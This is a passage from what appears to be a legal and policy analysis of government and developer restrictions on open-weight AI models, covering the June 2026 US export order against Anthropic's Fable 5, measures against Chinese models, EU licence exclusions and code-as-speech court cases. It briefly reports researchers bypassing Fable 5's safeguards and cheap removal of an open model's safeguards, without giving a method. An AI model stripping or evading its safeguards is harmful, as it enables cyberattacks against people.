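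The control on closed weights never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

A more general protection, older than the Diffusion Rule, still covers published weights. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, export controls don't apply to unclassified software or technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example by posting it on an open website. In August 2026 the regulation had exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun, but none for AI models.

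This protection might not cover a model whose licence forbids users to pass it on, because such a licence might not meet the condition about further dissemination. Commerce could also add an exception for powerful models without asking Congress, as it did for gun files in 2020, because the protection is part of a regulation. A developer could challenge that exception in court, using arguments from the encryption disputes of the 1990s.

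### Eighteen days without Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a US export order that applied to them. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had about 90 minutes to comply, and the order covered even its own foreign employees.

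The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The breadth of this one was new, as it covered foreigners everywhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first enforcement of export controls to limit access to an AI model.

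Commerce cited two legal grounds, and both have problems. The first was a regulation on military intelligence users from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order would also cover a Canadian student or a French bank. The second was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that even if the models were controlled technology, it is doubtful that using them counts as an export.

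The doubt comes from the word "release". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The company must release the technology itself, however, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that foreign laboratories can train a rival on a model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export under the regulations, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

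A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, partly on this ground. Commerce lifted the control a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said BIS had not consulted other departments as it would for an ordinary licence, and did not have to.

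Commerce lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June Commerce withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

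Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises from Lutnick's letter that Anthropic made in return: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but it set no criteria for judging either.

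### Whether the June action helps or hurts the case for bias

At first sight, the episode counts against the idea that American officials single out open models, because the government's most drastic action against any AI model targeted a closed one. Later in the summer, officials also finished a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models.

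But a single case is weak evidence of how officials choose their targets, and this one was unusual. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The dispute may have had more to do with Anthropic than with closed models. The order was also practical because Anthropic could obey it within hours, but it would have achieved almost nothing if Fable 5's weights had been on Hugging Face.

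Commerce's justification for the order gives the critics a stronger argument. Commerce objected that a user could bypass the model's safeguards. Users can bypass the safeguards of any open-weight model, usually more thoroughly, by retraining it. An official who applied the June standard consistently would therefore have to object to every open model with similar abilities. Open developers also could not resolve the objection with the kind of promises Anthropic made.

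The law does not prevent Commerce from trying to block an open release. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself rather than its output. The protection for published software covers material that is already public, so BIS could send a letter to a company that was still preparing a release. Kessler warned the committee that BIS can "limit the dissemination of the models" if a company does not cooperate with the voluntary review scheme, and publishing a model's weights disseminates it about as widely as possible. No such letter about a planned open release is known, but BIS doesn't publish these letters, and a recipient might not disclose one.

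So far, officials have not applied the June standard to open models. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China describes a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that the committees say was considered too dangerous for general release. The federal standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations to date, and the committees put the cost of removing its safeguards at a few thousand dollars. No American order is known to have stopped anyone from hosting or downloading it. A competitor's test is imperfect evidence that the two models were equally dangerous, but it suggests that officials treated open-weight models more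 leniently that summer.

The June order may have helped open developers. Dawn reports that interest in open models grew after the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. It quotes a start-up founder who had lost access to Fable 5 and thought the episode strengthened the case for open source. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, so price probably explains much of the fall.

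### American measures against Chinese open models

Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials have discussed restricting them since early 2025. Some restrictions are law, but others exist only as bills or as plans described by unnamed sources.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect on downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Hawley's bill | Proposed in January 2025, not law | Could make it illegal to bring Chinese models into the United States |
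| Pentagon exclusion of DeepSeek | Law since December 2025 | Covers copies on the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for it |
| Zhipu on the Entity List | In force | Limits what Americans send to Zhipu, not what they download |
| Sanctions, warnings and duties for hosts | Reported in July 2026 as options | Could lead American hosts to drop Chinese models |
| House committees' recommendations | Proposed in November 2026 | None unless someone acts on them |

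Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the most sweeping proposal on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek published R1. His bill, which has not become law, would ban the import of AI technology developed in China, with penalties taken from export law that include up to 20 years in prison. Downloading a Chinese model could well count as importing that technology, although the bill was not written specifically about open weights. It is probably the only measure in this section that would make an ordinary download a crime.

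In early 2025 the Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, and several states banned it from official devices. Most of these decisions concerned the app, which sends what people type to servers in China. The defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 goes further by requiring the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems and to keep contractors from using it in their defence work. The ban applies even if a contractor runs R1 on its own computers, so this law, which is in force, restricts the use of downloaded weights.

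The purchasing ban covers what the government buys and uses. A defence contractor may still run R1 for its other customers, and DeepSeek may continue publishing models. Such a ban can have wider effects, since a company may find it simpler to drop a model than to separate its defence work from the rest. But that company would have a much weaker claim to have lost its freedom to use open models than one that could not legally download them.

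The Entity List restricts trade in the other direction, because American companies need a licence to send most goods, software or technology to a listed business. Zhipu continued to publish models that Americans could download after Commerce listed it in January 2025. S&P Global, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that as of 17 July 2026 BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list then, and no later listing of either is known. The chip-access rule of 19 November could delay a Chinese company's next model by limiting its access to chips, but it does not affect weights the company has already published.

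The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, citing Axios, says that in July 2026 officials were considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories, security warnings, and an executive order that would impose security requirements and legal liability on American companies hosting Chinese models. The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules against Chinese open-source models a year earlier, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 strengthened supporters of restrictions.

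Making hosts liable would probably restrict access to weights the most. A company like Hugging Face or Amazon cannot be sure that a model has no hidden flaws, and it might drop a free model if it had to pay for whatever went wrong. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted a milder approach that creates "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" while leaving the large cloud companies willing to offer the models. If he is right, there may never be an order to challenge, and critics would have to prove a chilling effect from the decisions of banks and hospitals. No executive order of this kind is known to have followed by late November.

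In a seven-month investigation, the House committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies use Chinese open models widely, mainly because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. Their five headings of recommendations cover building an American alternative, tracking which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. The report is not binding, and none of the headings mentions a ban, but the Huawei comparison suggests that the chairmen would want to act before Chinese models become hard to remove.

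### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek published R1, Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind DeepSeek's service what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they had trained their models. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

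The order did not cover R1's weights, which remained on Hugging Face. An Italian company could still download the model and run it on its own machines. Doing so sent no customer data to DeepSeek, so the authority's main concern did not arise. The company could therefore keep using R1 lawfully, provided it followed data protection law itself.

The authority had treated a closed American service in much the same way. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. South Korea's regulator was also concerned with DeepSeek's service when it had the company suspend new downloads of its app in February 2025. The app returned in April. These cases are about how companies handle users' data, and they show little sign of hostility to published weights.

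Privacy law could also apply to a model's weights, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that authorities may be able to order a developer to erase a model trained unlawfully. A closed developer could comply by deleting its files, but an open developer could not delete copies that others had already downloaded, which is also the difficulty with a recall under the AI Act. No authority is known to have ordered the erasure of a published language model.

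### Reports that China might restrict its own models

China could reduce the supply of open weights more than any measure described so far by telling its companies to stop publishing them. As of November, the House committees said only that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and no published Chinese rule to that effect is known. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, and the Zhipu model that worried the committees was available in September, so open releases continued despite the reports.

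The committees also had a reason to emphasise the possibility, because it supports their warning that American companies could come to depend on models that China may later withhold, but the reports could still be right. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos are considered risky, China will not want them to be open either. A Chinese restriction for that reason would be a serious loss for users of open models everywhere, but they could hardly blame SB 53 or the AI Act for it.

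### Safety language and trade aims

Some critics think safety is partly a pretext for protecting American companies, and the measures against Chinese models are their best evidence. The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that AI companies account for much of the recent rise in American share prices. It also argues that a ban would do little for security, because criminals could still get the models abroad, while defenders would lose tools that Hugging Face considers better than commercial ones for some of their work.

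The House report gives the critics more support. It warns about stripped safeguards and hacked South Korean banks, but it also complains about prices that American developers struggle to match, and its first recommendation is to build an American competitor. If a company removed a Chinese model because of its hacking ability and switched to an equally capable American open model, it would gain very little safety. If officials encouraged that switch, trade or national rivalry would explain their behaviour better than concern about what the model can do.

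Officials reply that these measures have their own stated grounds, and several are reasonable. A defence department has good reason not to rely on a rival power's software, open or not. The House committees accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, which would be a legitimate complaint even if the developers had kept their weights private. The Italian authority had no American industry to protect, and it had already acted against OpenAI.

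Commercial motives alone also don't explain the American record well. In June 2026, the government shut down the best products of one of the country's leading AI companies for 18 days. The Biden administration had exempted open weights from its export rule even though free models compete with American companies' closed models. Security concerns explain both decisions better, although a grudge may also have contributed to the shutdown.

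The trade argument is therefore much stronger for the measures aimed at Chinese models than for export controls in general. It also supports a different complaint from the one about safety laws, because an administration that leaves open models out of its review scheme while considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories is distinguishing mainly by nationality. But so many of the leading open models are Chinese that American developers who build on them could still lose many of the models available to them, even if no official objects to open weights.

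## Releases withheld or licensed to exclude a territory

Developers sometimes limit their own releases without being ordered to. Meta refused to license some of its Llama models to people and companies based in the European Union. The Chinese internet company Tencent excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. Both restrictions are written down and specify a territory, so they are much easier to study than an abandoned release, but neither company's licence identifies the law it was worried about.

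### Meta's exclusion of the EU

In July 2024 Meta said it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" in a statement to Axios (*Scoop*, 2024). ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta did not specify its concerns.

Meta decided not to offer its future multimodal models in the EU because of data protection rather than the AI Act, according to Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU*. Meta wanted to train future models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It said it had sent EU users more than two billion notifications offering a way to opt out, and had briefed regulators months in advance. In June, Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to pause the training, and Meta paused it.

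Meta's other releases support this explanation. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that Meta kept the text-only Llama 3.1 family available in the EU. That family includes a 405-billion-parameter model, which is well above the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. The largest multimodal model that Meta withheld two months later, in Llama 3.2, had 90 billion parameters. If Meta had feared the Act's safety duties, it would presumably have withheld the larger model first.

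The geographic evidence is less clear. Meta did not exclude Britain, which has almost the same data protection law as the EU but no equivalent of the AI Act. That alone would make the AI Act the better explanation. But by the time Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it had announced that it would resume training on British users' posts after talks with the British regulator. It had no such plan yet for the EU.

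Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, rights to the multimodal models "are not being granted to you" if you live in the EU or run a company based there. Meta used the same clause for Llama 3.2 and 3.3. It did not affect Llama 3.3 70B because that model handles only text, as Meta confirmed when a user asked (ptrdvn, in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*). All the published Llama 4 models are multimodal, so the clause excluded European developers from the whole family. For Llama 3.2, Meta also blocked downloads from the EU on Hugging Face, according to Durner in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

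The clause still allows Europeans to use products that contain the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a company based outside the EU may sell such products in the EU and may have its EU office develop them. A start-up based in Paris therefore can't build on Llama 4, but a New York competitor can, using engineers in Paris, and can sell the product there.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can avoid responsibility for a model that someone else brings to the EU if the developer has clearly ruled out its use on the EU market, including inside other companies' products. Meta expressly allows those products, so its clause would be a poor way to avoid the AI Act. The clause may have been partly a bargaining move, since a company arguing with regulators benefits when European developers can see which models they are denied.

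Other developers released comparable models without such a clause. Mistral published Pixtral 12B, which also accepts images as input, under the Apache licence in the same month as Llama 3.2. European law therefore did not make such a release impossible, though Mistral, unlike Meta, had no social network whose posts it wanted to use.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Glimmer

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark and kept the weights private. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* suggests that Meta was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. This analyst's reading is at least as plausible as a legal explanation, though the timing would also fit a chilling effect, since SB 53 had been in force for three months and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models for eight.

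Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that handles text, images and video. It used the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and the standard text excludes no territory. So Meta released a multimodal model without its old EU restriction eight days after the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act.

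Data protection explains this sequence better. Meta released Llama 4 with the EU exclusion in April 2025. In May the Irish regulator completed its review, a German court declined to stop Meta from training on EU users' public posts, and Meta began the training. The obstacle Axios had described was largely gone by the time Meta released its next open model.

Muse Glimmer may be too small to show whether safety laws discourage open releases. Meta would have needed about 56 trillion tokens to train a model this size past 10^25 FLOP, where heavier duties apply, and it could be publishing small models while keeping powerful ones private for fear of those duties. It has also promised open weights for Muse Spark 1.2, which would be a better test.

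Meta said it released the model partly so that people could run a capable model without a network connection. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also gave a political reason, writing that America and its allies should lead in open-source AI. He complained that American laboratories face extra restrictions on training data, and asked for policy changes on data use and distillation. Constellation Research quotes no complaint about safety laws, though one would have fitted his argument. It adds a commercial motive, since Meta earns its money from advertising and can afford to give models away.

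### Tencent's three excluded territories

In December 2024, Tencent (2024) released the video model HunyuanVideo under a licence that did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent (2025) excluded the same places from the licence for its 3D model in January 2025. For the image model HunyuanImage 3.0, released that September, Tencent (2025) defined the licensed territory as the whole world except those three places. It also forbade licensees to use or display the model's output outside the territory. Read literally, this would stop a designer in Tokyo who made a poster with the model from displaying it in Paris.

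Tencent gives no reason for the exclusions, so the choice of territories is the main evidence of its motive. AI safety law is a poor explanation for all three. Britain has no such law, and South Korea's parliament passed its AI law a few weeks after the HunyuanVideo release, though Tencent could have anticipated it. All three territories have strict data protection laws, but so does Japan, which Tencent did not exclude. Copyright explains why Japan was not excluded, because Japanese law gives developers unusual freedom to train on copyrighted works, but not why the United States was also left off the list, since copyright owners have sued AI developers there more than anywhere else.

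Tencent's licence bans all use in the EU, even of the output, which is close to what the Commission's guidelines require from a developer that wants to stay off the EU market. The AI Act may therefore have contributed to the EU part of the clause, and data protection or copyright may account for the rest. But the law did not force Tencent to exclude the EU, since Alibaba published a comparable video model, Wan 2.1, under the Apache licence in February 2025.

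Tencent has since dropped the exclusion for its main language model. It released *Hy3 preview* in April 2026 under its own licence, which VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* describes as geographically restricted. On 6 July, Tencent (2026) released the finished Hy3 under Apache 2.0 for developers worldwide. On Tencent's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and removing the "EU license blocks". Tencent also offers the model through Cafe24, a South Korean company.

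Tencent has not explained why it dropped the territorial restrictions. VentureBeat reports that they had hindered adoption, which is probably reason enough. The AI Act may even have encouraged the change, because the Apache licence qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption and Tencent's old licence did not. Tencent opened Hy3 to Europeans less than a month before the Commission could enforce the Act, and to South Koreans after their country's AI law had taken effect in January.

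| Model | Published | Territory excluded | AI Act duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (multimodal) | September 2024 | EU | Not yet applicable |
| HunyuanVideo | December 2024 | EU, UK, South Korea | Not yet applicable |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | EU | Not yet applicable |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | EU, UK, South Korea | Applicable |
| Hy3 | July 2026 | None | Applicable |
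| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None | Applicable and enforceable |

Across these six releases, the exclusions became less common as the AI Act's duties took effect, the opposite of what should have happened if the Act were driving them. However, the releases come from only two companies, and the models differ in kind.

### Kimi K3 and the releases that went ahead

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, and developers around the world could use, copy, modify and distribute it (Feng 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). The Next Web reports that developers ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. One would expect the AI Act to deter the release of a model this capable, which is probably above the systemic-risk threshold.

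Moonshot published Kimi K3 six days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The release fit the company's schedule, after Kimi K2 in July 2025 and K2.5 in January 2026, which suggests that Moonshot was not rushing to beat the deadline. Publishing before that date also gained the company little, because K3 was nearly a year too late for the Act's grace period.

Like Moonshot's Kimi K3, two other powerful open models came out after the EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b three days after that date, and DeepSeek published V4-Pro in 2026. These releases rule out the critics' strongest forecast, that the laws would end powerful open models. They are weaker evidence about how cautious companies with more to lose in Europe are. Moonshot may doubt that the Commission could collect a fine from it, whereas Meta has offices, customers and substantial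 revenue in Europe.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

By late November 2026, releases of large Chinese models seemed to be slowing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. People familiar with Moonshot expected that Kimi K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. Someone blaming safety laws for the slowdown could cite the binding requests that the Commission had sent to several Chinese firms since August.

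*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites sources who give different reasons. Chinese laboratories had been distilling American models, but Anthropic and OpenAI were getting better at blocking this. One source said these safeguards had delayed GLM-5.5. Moonshot has reportedly begun using answers from Google's and Meta's models instead. The chip-access rule of 19 November then threatened the rented overseas computing power that Moonshot relies on.

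The sources are anonymous and neither company responded, so this account could be incomplete. But if a law were deterring publication, the developer should have a finished model that it keeps private or sells only as a service. Z.ai had no finished model to withhold yet, because it was still hoping to complete training by the end of the year. Moonshot was trying to rent more computing power in Europe, which would be strange if it were trying to avoid European regulators, although the AI Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer trains them.

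The Moonshot delay is also still a forecast. At Moonshot's usual six-month pace, K4 would be due in January 2027, so it was not yet late in November. The mid-2027 estimate assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, but operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain licences.

If Z.ai finished GLM-5.5, sold access to it and kept the weights private, a legal explanation would be worth reconsidering. Otherwise, these delays could badly mislead anyone counting releases. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, six weeks after the chip rule. Someone comparing totals might find fewer large open models in the first half of 2027 than in the second half of 2026 and attribute the drop to the Act when chip controls had caused it.

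### What a before-and-after comparison would need

Too few models have been released to show whether large open-weight releases declined after the EU duties began in August 2025. In the 19 months before then, three open-weight models are known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, all of them from 2024. The roughly 16 months since have produced one clear case, Grok 2, and two possible ones, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The earlier rate would predict about 2.5. If releases arrive at random at that rate, one or none would appear about 28% of the time, so a count of one would not prove a decline. If both possible cases are included, the total of three is slightly more than expected.

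A better comparison would also follow models that the law does not cover, because the popularity of open weights changes for many other reasons. Let A be the share of covered models that developers publish with open weights, and B the same share among models too small to be covered. The estimated effect of the law is then:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

If open publication falls from 30% to 20% in group A and from 50% to 45% in group B, the law's apparent effect is a drop of 5 percentage points, not 10, because open publication was declining anyway. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. The chip rule violates that assumption because it mostly hurts developers of very large models.

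A before-and-after comparison also depends on the start date chosen. The AI Act became law in August 2024, its general-purpose duties began a year later, and enforcement began a year after that. A developer that anticipated the duties might have changed its plans before any of these dates. The "before" period would then already include some restrictions caused by the law, and the comparison would understate its effect. Developers might also train models just below the threshold to avoid the safety duties. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a possible example, but the estimate of its compute is too rough to confirm this.

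The critics' forecasts about SB 1047 include no comparison of this kind, and no one could make one from Epoch AI's list of large models without first updating it and adding each model's licence, its release date in each territory and the developer's announced plans. The plans are especially important because public promises, such as Musk's about Grok 3 and Meta's about Muse Spark 1.2, are among the few ways to spot a model that never came out.

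## Court cases on encryption code, DVD decryption, gun files and Tornado Cash

Too few powerful open-weight models exist to show how a court would treat an order against one. But courts have ruled on laws against publishing other kinds of software, starting with encryption programs in the 1990s. In most of these cases the publisher relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, so the rulings matter much more for American statutes like SB 53 than for the EU AI Act.

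### Encryption code

For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, and anyone exporting it needed a licence. The government wanted to keep foreign governments and criminals from using codes that American intelligence agencies could not break. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it, because foreigners could download it.

Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Copies soon appeared abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years over a possible illegal export. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had broken the law. PGP stayed in circulation throughout the investigation, and by the time it ended, MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, which people could lawfully send abroad and scan back into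 a computer.

As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he wanted to publish as both a paper and a program. He asked officials for permission first, and they told him he needed a licence for either form, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. He sued, and in May 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel agreed with him. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) found that the export rules in effect required a licence before publication. American courts are especially suspicious of such systems, which they call prior restraints, because an official can suppress speech by withholding permission.

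The Bernstein ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a gun-file case, Judge Krause (2026) reviewed the older decisions and found that the Bernstein majority had relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to state ideas precisely and check each other's results. The majority took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs, because nobody had shown that people used it to express anything. One of the two judges in the majority added that code's function of controlling a computer is not protected. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was simply a tool.

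The ruling also lasted less than five months. Chief Judge Hug withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and it never did. The appeals opinion has had no legal force since 1999, though people still cite Bernstein for establishing that code is speech.

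Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute. He wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law, to show students how computers work, according to *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001), a Harvard Law Review comment. Officials let him export a printed book chapter that contained the code. The electronic version could have had the same text, but officials said it would need a licence if it contained controlled software, according to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

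In *Junger v. Daley*, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, rejecting the lower court's finding that such code was not expressive enough. Chief Judge Martin's opinion compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not strike down the export rules on encryption. It sent the case back for the lower court to weigh the government's reasons for the rules, which the government had just amended.

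Under the amended rules of January 2000, anyone could post encryption source code publicly without a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notice requirement for standard encryption. Bernstein and Junger got what they wanted through a change in the regulations, and no appeals ruling against the export controls remained in force. Their lawsuits probably helped, but software companies that wanted to sell secure products abroad had also been lobbying for the change.

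### DVD decryption

Film studios scrambled DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. According to The IT Law Wiki, in September 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two other people took apart a licensed player and figured out how the scrambling worked. They then wrote DeCSS, a program that removes the scrambling. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program's source code and object code on the magazine's website.

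Eight studios sued Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans trafficking in tools for bypassing copy protection. In January 2000 a judge ordered him to take down DeCSS, the DVD decryption program. He complied, but kept linking to other sites that had it and urged more people to post it. The final injunction therefore barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that carried it. The appeals court upheld both parts in *Universal v Corley*.

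In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated the DVD decryption program DeCSS as speech but still upheld a ban on it. The court found that the First Amendment covered the code because a programmer could learn something from it, even from the object code, which few people ever read. But the law applied to DeCSS because the program could unscramble a film, and it would have applied equally to a version that taught nobody anything. The court therefore treated the ban as content-neutral, meaning that it did not depend on the ideas in the code.

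A content-neutral law has to pass intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and may not restrict substantially more speech than that interest requires. A city can limit the volume of a concert, for example, because the limit protects people's sleep and applies whatever the band plays. In Corley's case, preventing film piracy was a substantial interest, and the court thought the ban on posting DeCSS was a reasonable way to pursue it, since anyone who downloaded the program could use it within moments. Corley could still write about the program and criticize the law.

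The injunction bound Corley and his company, but not the many other people who already had the file. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003, and free software that plays DVDs without a licence is still easy to find.

### Gun files and the State Department

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, published files for a 3D-printed pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether they needed export approval. The export rule was meant to keep weapons technology from foreigners, but because anyone could download files from the website, it also kept them from Americans. Defense Distributed complied, although other people had already copied the files. It sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals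 court that covers Texas, refused to lift the restriction while the case went on, without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

In July 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to let the company publish the files. A group of states sued at once, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement the day before the files were due to go online. He later ruled that the State Department had not properly explained why it changed its position. The ruling was procedural and did not concern free speech. In 2020 the government moved control of most gun files to the Commerce Department, whose rules still require a licence to post files that a machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun. The states tried to stop that move too, but lost on appeal in 2021.

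*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law-journal essay, points out that the settlement ended only the federal dispute. New Jersey had opened another dispute.

### New Jersey's gun-file law

In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for use by the state's residents. He relied on negligence and public nuisance, and California used public nuisance against OpenAI eight years later. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute, to anyone in New Jersey without a manufacturer's licence, design files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. Publishing the files online counts as distributing them.

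New Jersey's statute directly restricts publishing files, and it was aimed at a particular publisher. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the company's request for a Supreme Court hearing, says that at the signing ceremony the attorney general named Wilson and his supporters, promised stronger tools to stop them and warned, "we will come after you." Blackman and Flores are the company's lawyers, but the attorney general's remarks were public.

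Since 2020 Defense Distributed has again offered its files online, but it refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States. The law has mostly changed who can get the files from the company's website.

The company's challenge took eight years, partly because courts in Texas and New Jersey could not agree on which of them should hear it. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled against the company. Writing for a unanimous panel, Judge Krause agreed with the earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not do so automatically. When code is covered, a court must test the law against free-speech standards, and the law can still pass, as the DVD law did. "Purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not covered, so courts do not apply that test to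 laws restricting it.

To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint barely addressed these points. The complaint listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it did not explain what the files did or which of them the statute banned. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add those details.

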